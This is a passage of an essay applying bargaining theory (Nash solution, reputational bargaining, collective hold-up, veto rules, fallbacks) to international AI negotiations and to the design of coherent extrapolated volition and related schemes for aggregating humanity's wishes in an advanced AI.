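Misreporting can also distort an AI system that a developer trains on many people's judgements. Suppose five groups rate how cautious a model should be with risky requests, from 0 to 10. Their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the developer trains the model to match the average, which is 5. The group that wants 6 can answer 10 and raise the average to 5.8. The group that wants 4 can then answer 0 and bring it back to 5. The model ends up the same as if everyone had been honest, but the developer believes that two moderate groups hold extreme views.

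Using the middle answer instead of the average removes this incentive. The middle answer is 5, and it stays at 5 if the group that wants 6 answers 10. That group could change the result only by answering below 5, which would make the model even less cautious. But the middle answer doesn't reflect how much each group cares, so a group that faces serious harm counts no more than one with a mild preference. Using the middle answer also prevents misreporting only if each group prefers results closer to the one it wants. If the caution people want depends on how the model handles privacy, for example, they may gain by misreporting. Parties that set the values of a jointly built system by survey would have to weigh these faults against the average's incentive to exaggerate.

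### A reputation for never yielding

A party can back up an exaggerated demand by refusing to compromise. This works if the others think it might never yield, because of its convictions or because its parliament would not let it. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2023) builds on a model of this by Abreu and Gul (2000), in which two parties each demand a share and then wait. A stubborn party never accepts less than its demand, while a flexible one concedes when that serves its interests, and only the party itself knows which type it is. The longer a flexible party imitates a stubborn one, the more convinced the other side becomes that it is stubborn.

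Suppose two parties divide 100, each demands 60, and both discount the future at a rate of 0.10 a year. A flexible party gets 40 if it concedes and 60 if the other side concedes first. As in the war of attrition, it is willing to wait only if the other side concedes at a rate of 0.10 × 40/20 = 0.2 a year. Each side's reputation for stubbornness then grows at that same rate. If B initially sees a 10% chance that A is stubborn, B will take 11.5 years to become certain of it. If A initially sees a 5% chance that B is stubborn, A will take 15 years.

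A flexible party would give in once it was sure that the other would never yield, so both reputations have to reach certainty at the same time. B starts with the weaker reputation and has to catch up by conceding immediately half the time. If B doesn't concede, A raises its estimate that B will never yield from 5% to 10%. A's expected payoff is therefore 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50, and a flexible B's is 40. If both had started at 5%, each could have expected only 40, so A gains 10 from B thinking it five percentage points more likely that A will never yield.

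A party can fight over a clause that hardly matters to it because it fears that conceding would invite more demands. Fearon notes that a leader may choose a costly war if a concession would encourage other states to make demands, and that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A government that expects to negotiate with the same partners over chips, inspections and military AI has a similar reason to refuse a small concession on any of them.

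### What an outside judge changes

Ekmekci and Zhang then allow one party to take its demand to a judge who can tell whether it is justified. A party with a justified demand issues an ultimatum as soon as it gets the chance, which in practice may mean once it has collected its evidence. The other side must then give in or face the judge. A party with no evidence can issue the same ultimatum as a bluff.

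Access to a judge can also hurt a bluffer. If the bluffer issues no ultimatum, the other side doubts its case more, because a party with a good case would probably have issued one by now. Ekmekci and Zhang find that access can help a bluffer only if its initial reputation for being justified is neither very weak nor very strong. Access may never help if going to the judge is expensive or if the other side can respond cheaply. When both parties start with almost no such reputation, access can only hurt the party that has it.

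Independent technical testing could put the same pressure on a party that objects to an AI rule on safety grounds. Suppose a company claims that an audit would let thieves copy its model, and a laboratory could check this in a month. If the company hasn't asked for a check after a year, the other parties have reason to doubt the claim. They would have little reason to doubt it after two weeks, since even an honest company needs time to prepare. Testing couldn't resolve an objection that a share is too small, because no test can establish what share is fair.

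Making the judge easy to reach doesn't always help. In an earlier version of the paper, Ekmekci and Zhang (2021) found that if both parties can issue ultimatums often enough, neither may build up a reputation and the talks can go on forever.

### Sincere judgements that favour the person making them

In these models, a party that exaggerates knows it is exaggerating, but in real disputes many people who ask for too much seem to believe they are asking for what is fair.

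*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an early experiment by Messick and Sentis. Participants heard that one person had earned $25 for seven hours' work and had to say what a second person should earn for ten hours. Those who imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, compared with $30.29 for those who imagined that the other person had.

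Babcock and colleagues then tested whether this kind of bias prevents settlements. They gave 49 pairs of American business students the same 27 pages about a plaintiff suing a defendant for $100,000 over a road accident. A judge had already read the material and set the award at $30,560. Before negotiating, the students guessed the award, and they earned money or course credit if they came close. They then had 30 minutes to settle, making sealed offers every five minutes. Each five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never settled, the judge's award applied. The results counted toward their grades.

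In the 26 pairs that negotiated without further instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 65% of the pairs settled. In the other 23 pairs, both students first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, and 96% settled. They also settled faster and spent about half as much on legal fees. Since all the students had the same documents and a reason to guess accurately, bluffing can't easily explain the gap in the first group.

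The size of the effect is uncertain. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, 1995) varied whether people learned their role before or after reading the case. Hippel and Hoeppner (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success and their results largely in line with the original. In a further analysis, they found that the fall in settlements came entirely from people weighing the legal arguments in their own favour.

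Professional negotiators may not be much better. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier research in which both lawyers and law students judged fairness in self-serving ways when they represented a client. Diplomats and company lobbyists also represent clients, often for years.

Asking negotiators to list the weaknesses in their own position is useful because nobody has to work out who is sincere. A mediator in AI talks could ask every delegation to write down the best arguments against its own position before the first offer. This would do little to stop a deliberate bluffer, and governments have political commitments that business students do not, but it would take almost no effort to try.

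### Tests a negotiator can use

The most direct way to test an objection is to offer to fix the problem it names. If a government rejects inspections because foreign inspectors might steal secrets, the other parties can propose a method that needs no foreign inspectors and ask in advance whether the government would sign on those terms. A sincere objector should accept, while a government that really wants more chips will find another fault in the draft. The Soviet Union's fear of spying in the 1950s looks fairly sincere by this standard, since serious arms talks followed once satellites made it possible to count missiles without inspectors.

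A sincere party may reject a change that addresses its stated objection because it had other reasons it didn't give. It may also distrust the change because of who offered it. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes research showing that people devalue concessions made by their opponents, so it can help if a neutral mediator proposes the change. A strategic party may accept the change because it wanted that concession all along. For example, a company might complain that an audit is insecure in order to get a weaker one.

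Another test is to compare a party's objections across issues. If a government calls computing thresholds unscientific when they would restrict its own companies but supports them when they restrict a rival's, its objection probably has little to do with science. But a sincere party may show the same pattern because of self-serving bias. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, proposed that teachers' unions and school boards each choose comparison districts whose salaries support their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review this research on Pennsylvania schools as evidence of the same bias found in their experiments.

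The stronger this bias is, the weaker the test. Suppose a strategic party's objections match its interests on 90% of issues, and a sincere, unbiased party's match on 50%. If a negotiator starts with even odds and sees four matches in a row, the chance that the party is strategic rises to 91%. If sincere parties are biased and match on 75% of issues, the same four matches raise it to only 67%. An objection that goes against the party's own interests is better evidence of its motives, although a shrewd party may raise a minor one to look principled.

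A party can also show that it is serious by accepting a loss, or the risk of one, for its position. Fearon lists ways states do this, such as mobilising troops or making public threats that would embarrass their leaders if they backed down. Such steps are evidence of determination only if a less determined party would be unwilling to take them. Even then, they show how much the party wants to win, not whether it believes its stated reason. Dulles was willing to endure an arms race because he expected better terms. Wealthy parties can afford to bluff, and a poor country with a sincere objection may be unable to afford any such step. Fearon also warns that these signals can make war more likely.

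Negotiators can test sincerity better by asking an objector to accept a burden that is tied to the objection. For example, they can ask a company that calls a testing rule too weak to catch dangerous models to apply a stricter rule to its own models first. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would be reluctant to agree, unless its own models would pass easily.

When an objection rests on a prediction, negotiators can test its sincerity by offering the objector a bet. Suppose a company claims a 60% chance that a licensing rule will drive AI developers abroad within two years. Another party offers to sell it, for 40, a contract that pays 100 if this happens. If the company believes its claim, it expects to gain 60 − 40 = 20. If it privately puts the chance at 10%, it expects to lose 30. It might still accept if appearing sincere would win it terms worth more than 30, so the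 bet has to be large compared with what is in dispute. Negotiators can also write such contracts into the agreement.

A company may refuse to bet on its prediction because it dislikes risk or doubts that anyone will judge the outcome fairly, so a refusal doesn't prove bad faith. A company that accepts may still be wrong, since the students in Babcock and colleagues' experiment made biased guesses even though accurate ones earned a reward. The company might also help its prediction come true by moving abroad itself.

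A negotiator can often decide how to respond to an objection without being sure it is sincere. If conceding a point means giving up 4 units of value and losing the agreement means giving up 20, conceding is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of losing the agreement by more than 20 percentage points. That risk matters more than sincerity, because a party that sincerely thinks a clause is unfair may sign anyway, and a party that is bluffing may wait too long and lose the deal.

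### Accusing the other side of bluffing

Calling an objection strategic can itself be a bargaining move. If other governments believe the accusation, the objector loses some of its reputation for firmness and may have to concede sooner. The accuser also avoids answering the objection, which is dangerous if the objection concerns a real safety problem. Since a party could easily make the accusation against sincere and insincere opponents alike, outsiders should give it little weight without separate evidence that the objection is strategic.

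A negotiator who accuses the other side of objecting strategically may well believe the accusation. Babcock and colleagues found that people who were told about self-serving bias expected to see it in their opponents but thought they were immune. Chinese officials who see an American safety proposal as a trap, and American officials who see a Chinese demand for chips as a pretext, could both be making this mistake.

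A negotiator who suspects a bluff does better to keep the suspicion private and offer the other party what it says it needs, on condition that it signs. A public accusation makes the offer harder to accept, because the party would look like it was admitting it had been bluffing.

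## Deciding who has a say, a share and a veto

Parties also bargain over who belongs to the negotiation. A party has a say if its wishes influence the terms, a share if it receives part of what the agreement produces, and a veto if it can stop the agreement alone. A government can promise poor countries a share of AI income without letting them vote on the rules. A company that owns the only suitable chip factory has a veto in practice, even if no treaty mentions it. A party that is losing the argument over terms can therefore gain by changing who decides them.

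Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to remove this motive for conflict, but its readers still found much to dispute about whom it should count.

### A design that nobody should want to fight over

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky 2004) begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants. Under CEV, a superintelligence would apply the same thinking to all of humanity and to much harder questions. It would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together.

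Yudkowsky writes that the strength and clarity of preferences would matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled one among 60%. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. While revising the essay, he came to doubt that such rules belonged in the starting design, because people who must compromise on everything would find it almost impossible to abolish that requirement.

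One of Eliezer Yudkowsky's aims in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic". The initial dynamic is the procedure the AI starts with and may later replace. A programmer who writes his own principles into a superintelligence gives everyone with other principles a reason to stop him or to build one first.

Yudkowsky tests rival proposals by removing names. He imagines a man named Dennis who thinks he should own the world and complains that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is unfair to him. Yudkowsky asks whether everyone else would want a programmer to listen to Dennis. They can't reply that the programmer should give the world to them instead, because he deletes the adviser's own name from any advice. This leaves only general policies, and few people would recommend giving in to people like Dennis. Yudkowsky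 likewise thinks the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

He then imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American who was writing the same program. The American would ignore an instruction to follow the Koran and would never agree to consult only Muslims. The best advice he might accept is to consult what everyone in the world would want if they were better informed, and the terrorists should then follow that advice themselves.

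This reasoning does not persuade people who are sure they are right. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether even cautious projects would have anything left to fight over. He suggests that as long as they don't know either, they can agree not to care.

### Agreeing on a method before anyone knows the result

Arbital illustrates this suggestion with an example from physics. Millikan believes an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes the figure is a million times smaller. Each would object to an AI that had the other's number built in, and a number in between would satisfy neither. But both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability and favours simpler explanations. Arbital notes that this is easier to agree on before the AI has produced an answer.

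The same holds for Alice and Bob, who expect to disagree about morality even after learning everything relevant. Alice would like the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes, but she needs Carol's support. Carol would support her only if she thought Alice's wishes would turn out closer to her own than Bob's would. Since nobody has worked out any of these wishes yet, Alice has little with which to persuade Carol, and the obvious alternative is to count all three people's wishes.

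Overconfidence makes it harder to agree on how to divide a prize, but it can make it easier to agree on a method for deciding who is right. Suppose two groups want a prize worth 100 and know that a race for it would be a coin toss, so racing is worth 50 to each. If each also thinks a neutral method is 70% likely to prove it right, each values the method at 70 and will agree to use it. Once the result arrives, the losing group may refuse to accept it. Arbital therefore recommends setting up commitments or checks and balances early, so that whoever eventually builds the AI still follows the method.

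CEV is far from being a method that parties could agree to use. Arbital calls it far too difficult for a first advanced AI and treats it as a target for a later one. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation, and proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, parts of which people can already check against outside evidence. Other work questions whether people's extrapolated wishes would agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of a hidden goal for humanity that AI must help us discover. If people's wishes still differed however much they learned, CEV would not settle most questions, and the parties would still have to bargain over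 them.

Negotiators can agree on rules before they know whom the rules will hurt. For example, governments could agree on how a laboratory will test models for dangerous abilities before anyone knows whose models will fail.

### Whose wishes count

Nobody can predict the result of extrapolation, but people can easily see which way of counting favours them. Not knowing the result therefore does much less to prevent a fight over whom to include.

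Arbital proposes counting everyone now alive. It regards this group as a Schelling point, a choice people tend to settle on because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it too. The living include everyone in current politics and, unlike the dead, might withdraw their support or fight if the project ignored them. If the living later think it fair to count the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, their extrapolated wishes can include him.

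Animals could get a share without a say. If people would care about animals after learning more, their extrapolated wishes would protect the animals. Giving animals votes would settle in advance whether they deserve that care, and their own extrapolated wishes might be horrifying. Arbital includes young children and uncontacted tribes, though they have no more power to protest than animals do. It argues that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that ignoring them would be unkind, that their relatives might take offence and that including them keeps the boundary simple. These are decent reasons, but they appeal to kindness, whereas the case against counting animals and the dead relied partly on their inability to object. Someone who wanted a different boundary could exploit this change in reasoning.

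The Arbital commenter who doubted that abundance would end such conflicts also doubts that any rule for whose wishes count is obvious enough to stop the argument. One person might want equal weight for every living person, while another might include every creature whose wishes anyone could plausibly extrapolate. A rich person might prefer weights based on present influence, an old-fashioned one might count all humans who have ever lived, and a parent of many children might count future generations. The commenter considers these a tiny fraction of the plausible rules, each of which has someone who gains by arguing for it.

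The table shows how much influence three invented groups would have under three of these rules. One group is small and rich, one is large, and one has a fast-growing population.

| Group | Equal weight for each living person | Weight by present influence | Weight by future population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 25% | 40% |
| Growing | 30% | 15% | 55% |

Each group does best under a different rule, so they might vote on which rule to use. If every living person has one vote, the large group has a majority and chooses equal weight. If votes are weighted by influence, the rich group chooses that rule. If they are weighted by future population, the growing group does the same. Each way of counting votes leads to the matching rule, so the groups would have to settle the same dispute before they could vote.

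Voting may still narrow the dispute. Equal weight for the living is the second choice of both the rich and the growing group, so if each group had one vote, it would beat either alternative by two to one. This partly supports Arbital's view that people would settle on it. But one vote per group is also a weighting, and it gives the rich group a third of the votes even though it has only a tenth of the people.

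Winning such a vote would not make the rule last. The commenter points out that giving everyone equal weight takes influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who can obstruct the project. They argue that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect.

Suppose that without agreement the rich, large and growing groups could secure 30, 15 and 5 of the 100 units of influence, and conflict would destroy the other 50. Equal weight per person would give the rich group only 10, so it would refuse. Each group could instead receive its fallback plus a share of the remaining 50 based on population. The rich group would then get 30 + 5 = 35, the large group 15 + 30 = 45 and the growing group 5 + 15 = 20, and all three would do better than by fighting. But this rule rewards the ability to obstruct,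 so every group would have a reason to acquire more of it.

The commenter doubts that a neutral answer exists. Someone who woke up as dictator of the world and wanted to behave decently could divide all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people would have fair complaints about either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the rule for combining preferences from the standard of what is right. This distinction may help here, because a government can accept a voting rule as workable without conceding that it is just.

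### Changing the population to suit the rule

Baum (2020) argues that society has no single combined ethical view for an AI to follow. Designers must decide whose views count (which he calls standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). The parties can also bargain over each of these decisions.

Once the designers have decided on a rule, people can try to change the facts it depends on. In the story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Dr. Evil is losing the race to build advanced AI but has learned to copy human minds into computers. The week before CEV begins, he makes a trillion slightly different copies of himself. If each copy counts as a person, the rest of humanity has less than 1% of the weight.

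*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) treats the manipulation of society's combined values as a general weakness of systems that follow them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, warns in a summary that people could even use fertility policy or genocide to change whose values prevail. In a milder case, if an international AI body allocated votes by computing capacity, members would have a reason to build data centres to gain votes.

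Parties can block these schemes by fixing the date of the count before anyone has time to prepare, but any date favours somebody. One reader of the Dr. Evil story asks why the population of 2000 would be a fairer basis than that of 1900, since some groups grew faster than others in between. An early date at least excludes growth that people plan in order to win votes.

### A check by the contributors

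Arbital also describes a way to give the people behind a CEV project a veto without giving them a larger share. It addresses the fear that most of humanity, even after extrapolation, might want something monstrous, such as the slave-owning world described earlier. The AI would proceed in stages:

1. It works out what everyone alive would want.
2. It works out what the contributors to the project would want, weighted by their contributions, and lets them accept or reject the plan for everyone. They cannot amend it.
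3. If they accept, it carries out the plan. If they reject it, the AI draws up a fallback plan. This leaves out the parts of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on the fallback plan. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

Arbital defends the exclusion in the third stage as poetic justice. Someone who thinks it is acceptable to act without regard for others has no basis to complain when others leave him out.

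Strategic disagreement could distort the vote. If the contributors value the plan for everyone at 60, would tolerate anything above 20, and expect the fallback plan to be worth 70, they would reject an acceptable plan to get a better one. The AI therefore removes from their extrapolated reasoning any thought of what follows a rejection, leaving only the question of whether the plan is too horrible to allow.

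It makes a similar deletion for everyone else. If people knew that the contributors had a veto, they might limit their wishes to what the contributors would approve. The contributors would then shape the plan without ever voting against it. To prevent this, the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes as though there were no veto.

Human negotiators can copy the ban on amendments, which stops a veto holder from demanding changes clause by clause, but they can't delete each other's motives, so a parliament that expects a better draft after a rejection will still vote no. They would also have to agree on what counts as a contribution. Arbital mentions measuring what a person achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or what they achieved as a fraction of what was possible. A wealthy investor might prefer the first measure and a volunteer the last. A regulator who merely allowed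 the project to go ahead might not count as a contributor.

Any such check also lets people block improvements. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He warned that a good future would still contain things that horrify people today, much as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. In an Arbital thought experiment, ancient Greeks look at CEV's plan and cancel it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refuse to look, they might miss a programming error that turns their world into paperclips.

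### What each extra veto costs

If each of n parties independently has a 5% chance of blocking an agreement, the chance that nobody blocks it is 0.95ⁿ. That is 36% with 20 parties and about 0.006% with 190, roughly the number of countries in the world. For 190 parties to have an even chance of agreeing, each could have at most a 0.36% chance of blocking.

Dropping unanimity makes agreement much more likely. If only 19 of 20 parties need to sign, the chance of agreement rises from 36% to 74%. If only 15 need to sign, it is above 99.9%.

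In practice, parties do not decide independently. If one poor country objects to a draft, fifty may object, and if all 190 countries always objected to the same drafts, the chance of agreement would be 95%. Negotiators can also revise a draft to win over objectors. But a party with a veto can demand something in return for its consent, so it has more reason to object than it would without a veto.

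*Collective hold-up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2023) models one buyer who needs the consent of many sellers. The buyer might be a party leader who needs votes for a bill, or a leading AI power that wants signatures on a safety treaty. The buyer needs q of n identical sellers to sign, and meets them one at a time in random order. At each meeting, the two either agree on a payment or the seller remains uncommitted. Once q sellers have signed, the project goes ahead, giving v to the buyer and z to each seller, on top of any payments. Everyone knows these values and prefers to receive them sooner.

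If the sellers can dictate the price, the last one the buyer needs will demand almost all of v. The buyer foresees this and won't pay earlier signers anything. Each early seller must then choose between signing for nothing and waiting in the hope of being last, so the sellers end up in something like a war of attrition with each other.

When m signatures are still missing and sellers are holding out, the chance that a meeting produces one is

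(1 − δ)(n + m − q)z/(δv),

where δ is the value today of receiving 1 a round later. The chance falls as v rises, because a bigger prize for the last seller makes waiting more attractive.

Suppose the buyer needs three of five sellers, δ is 0.95 and the project is worth 1 to each seller. If it is worth 10 to the buyer, the negotiations take about 87 meetings on average, and each seller's expected payoff at the start is 0.27. If it is worth 100 to the buyer, they take about 860 meetings, and each seller's expected payoff falls to 0.04. If the buyer could dictate the terms, they would take three meetings. The sellers would pay the buyer a little to proceed, but each could still expect 0.81, much more than when sellers have the power to set the price.

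*Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2022) uses an earlier version of the model and finds that this can happen even if the project harms those who never sign. It also finds that when the buyer's gain is very large, sellers do best by giving up considerable bargaining power while keeping enough to get some payment.

The result depends on the buyer dealing with each seller separately and on sellers being unable to commit in advance to a modest price. Iaryczower and Oliveros note that standard models in which someone makes a public proposal to the whole group at once usually predict no delay. A government that negotiates with other countries one at a time, offering chips or aid for each signature, therefore risks a longer wait, particularly if everyone knows how badly it wants the treaty.

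### Unanimity, majorities and minorities

Requiring unanimity makes the hold-up worse. In the example where the project is worth 100 to the buyer, requiring all five sellers to sign raises the average number of meetings from about 860 to about 2,440. But under unanimity, sellers no longer gain by giving up their power. A buyer who dictates the terms can leave them with nothing, since no seller can refuse and rely on the others to complete the deal. They are better off keeping their power, even if their expected payoff is very small.

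Majority rule can cause delays of its own. In *Holdouts in Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, Pitchford and Wright (2012) study debt negotiations with governments that cannot repay. Single creditors hold up a settlement to get larger payments. Collective rules that secure equal repayment prevent this, but each creditor then has a reason to let the others bear the cost of negotiating, which may delay the settlement further.

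A majority can also settle too soon, according to research that Iaryczower and Oliveros cite. For example, a country might support a weak AI testing rule today, even though a better test is a year away, because it fears being left out of the majority that writes the later rule.

The greater danger of majority rule is that it can leave those who lose the vote worse off than if there were no agreement. Suppose five parties can produce 100 together, and each would get 10 without an agreement. Under unanimity, nobody gets less than 10, and they bargain over the other 50. Under majority rule, three of them can take 33 each and leave 1 for the other two to share.

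Parties will accept an arrangement they dislike only if they cannot leave it. Most of the world's governments could vote to ban very large training runs but could not easily make a country with its own chips and data centres comply. A powerful minority therefore has a veto in practice, whatever the voting rule. Poor countries that depend on others for computing power have no such protection, so a formal veto is worth most to them.

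Yudkowsky considered protecting minorities by having the AI grant each person their own wish instead of acting on humanity's combined wishes. He rejected this as a starting point because separate individuals would have no way to redesign the system together, while a collective could later choose to hand power to individuals. He also doubted that people would really want to abolish every power of a 95% majority. For example, a six-month-old baby's wishes might not include growing up, and adults may need to override them. He admitted that he might later be in an outvoted minority and regret the choice.

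Arbital describes another kind of protection, based on Nick Bostrom's model of a parliament in which members spend limited influence on the questions they care about most. A few people who care strongly about animals could prevail on that issue, though they would have less influence left for other matters. How well this works depends on what happens if the members fail to agree. If the fallback is to make a random member dictator, a cruel minority could extort everyone else.

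An AI treaty could protect minorities more simply by requiring different levels of consent for different decisions. Members might update technical thresholds by majority vote, since thresholds go out of date quickly, but require unanimity to change anyone's share of the income or computing power. A member that disliked a new threshold would then have a reason to claim that the change reduced its share, so the treaty would also have to specify who decides which voting rule applies.

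## Setting what happens if the talks fail

A veto is worth little to a party that badly needs an agreement, because the others know that party won't use it. Negotiators therefore compete over what happens if the talks fail as well as over the terms of an agreement, and they can start long before the talks begin.

### How fallbacks affect the division

Economists usually analyse this with the Nash bargaining solution. Each possible agreement gives each party some gain over its fallback, and the solution is the agreement for which the product of those gains is largest.

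When A and B divide 100 units and each gets nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is x(100 − x), where x is A's share. This is largest at x = 50. If A has a fallback of 20, the product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 60. That split gives 40 × 40 = 1,600, compared with 30 × 50 = 1,500 for an even split. In effect, A takes its 20 and the parties split the other 80 evenly. In general, A's share is 50 + (a − b)/2, where a and b are the fallbacks of A and B.

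The same method works when the parties value different things. If each group has a fallback of 50, the Nash solution on Tomasik's curve gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply the Nash bargaining solution to a person torn between moral theories. They note that theorists have derived it both from a short list of axioms and from Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. The solution doesn't depend on the scale each party uses to measure its gains, so nobody has to decide how much American income is worth one unit of Chinese security. Under one disputed axiom, removing options the parties would not have chosen leaves the result unchanged. Some theorists think the result should also depend on the most each party could have hoped for.

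The effect of a fallback depends on whether a party can use it while the talks continue. In Rubinstein's model with short rounds, A gets about 50 if neither side has a fallback. If A could get 20 only by leaving the talks for good, its share would stay at about 50, since B knows that A would not give up 50 for 20. But if A earns an income during the talks, it loses less by waiting, and its share rises. A company that can keep selling its models during negotiations is in this stronger position.

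### Threats

A party can get a larger share by improving its own fallback or by worsening the other's. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each have a fallback of 20 and would split 100 evenly. If A builds more data centres and raises its fallback to 40, the Nash solution gives it 60. If A instead prepares to sabotage B's data centres and lowers B's fallback to 0, A also gets 60.

If the talks fail, the developers have 60 between them after the building, but only 20 if A carries out the sabotage. With a 10% chance of failure, the expected total is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 with the building and 92 with the threat of sabotage. It would be 94 with no preparations, so a threat that A would really carry out lowers the expected total, even if A expects the talks to succeed.

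B can make the same preparations. If the preparations use up 4, each developer still gets more by making them, whatever the other does. When both prepare, both fallbacks drop to 0 and the split returns to 50 each, which leaves each with 46 after the preparations. If the talks failed, both would now have nothing.

A threat can raise a party's share even if carrying it out would hurt that party. If A threatens sabotage that would lower its own fallback from 20 to 15 and B's from 20 to 0, A's share is 57.5. But once the talks had failed, A would be 5 better off leaving B alone. B may therefore ignore the threat unless A finds a way to commit itself to carrying it out.

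### A parliament with a random dictator

The designers of a joint institution, or of an AI that acts for many people, may be able to choose what happens if negotiations fail. The best-known attempt to do this is the parliamentary model, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory is represented in an imaginary parliament by delegates, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote.

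Under ordinary majority rule, delegates with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) therefore has the delegates bargain as though a lottery would decide the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins. The delegates must not know this, which is easy to arrange because the parliament is imaginary but would be nearly impossible in a real one.

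If the delegates can't agree, each votes for its own favourite, so the fallback is the same as letting a randomly chosen delegate decide. If two groups hold 60% and 40% of the seats, and each values getting its own way at 100 and the other's way at 0, the fallback has an expected value of 60 for the first and 40 for the second. Both would prefer a compromise worth 70 to each. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. Theories with 40% of the seats want her to have pork pie, but the rest object strongly. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, which few would choose first but none strongly opposes.

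The result also depends on how many questions the parliament considers at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two moral theories with equal weight disagree about two choices. The first choice has much higher stakes than the second under one theory, and the reverse is true under the other. If the parliament bargains over the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average to each theory. If it bargains over both together, each theory can get its preferred option on the choice that matters more to it, and the result is worth 9 to each.

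### When some people want to do harm

Arbital's page on CEV suggested using Bostrom's procedure to combine the wishes of all humanity. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg pointed out that the procedure would give enormous power to a few people who want others to suffer.

Suppose 1% of people would use the AI to create a hell for everyone else. The other 99% want a good future, which they value at 1, compared with 0 for having nothing and −100 for the hell. If the talks fail and a random person decides, the 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. A guaranteed 0 would be slightly better, so they would accept an agreement that left them almost nothing. Without the 1%, they could have expected 1 if the talks failed.

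A worse hell gives the fanatics still more power. If the 99% value hell at −10,000, their fallback is worth 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, and they would accept a certain punishment worth −99 to avoid the risk. They could try to bargain for something better, but even an agreement they all preferred to the fallback might be far worse than having no AI. Cederborg sees no limit to how bad this lesser punishment could be, as long as the AI can think of something much worse.

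Cederborg imagines fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve eternal torment. They do not need to bluff, so testing their sincerity would only confirm the danger. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted this objection and called it more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. The objection also applies to a race for a decisive strategic advantage if a cruel competitor has even a small chance of winning.

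Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer use the random choice to threaten the heretics with hell. But an inquisitor might claim that punishment saves the heretic's soul, so the designers would have to decide what counts as concern. Dropping the random choice instead would let a narrow majority do whatever it liked to everyone else, as Cederborg notes.

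### Other possible fallbacks

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also discuss giving each party the value of its worst possible outcome. This rewards parties for inventing bad outcomes. In an example adapted from theirs, the first plan is worth 10 to A and 10 to B, the second 15 and 9, and the third 20 and 0. The worst values are 10 for A and 0 for B. Subtracting these from each plan's values and multiplying the results gives the second plan the largest product, 5 × 9 = 45.

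If B proposes a fourth plan, worth −50 to A and 0 to B, A's worst value falls to −50. The product for the first plan becomes 60 × 10 = 600 and the product for the second becomes 65 × 9 = 585, so B gets its favorite plan by proposing one that nobody would choose. Designers can prevent this by excluding any plan that is worse than another plan for one party and no better for anyone else.

Keeping the status quo as the fallback would protect Cederborg's heretics better, because nobody would have to accept a deal worth less than what they already have, whatever the fanatics want. But this fallback favours whoever is comfortable now. A rich country that can wait for an AI agreement gets better terms than a poor one that needs access to computing power soon. The status quo also changes while the parties talk, so a developer that keeps building improves its fallback every month. Negotiators could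 reduce the incentive to keep building by measuring what each party has on a fixed date, but they would need some way to stop developers from relying on what they built afterwards.

ROSE is a proposal meant to divide payoffs in a way that threats do not affect. It averages what each party would get if the parties took the initiative in different orders. If every party had a button that could reduce another's payoff at no cost to itself, the division would stay the same, however large the reduction.

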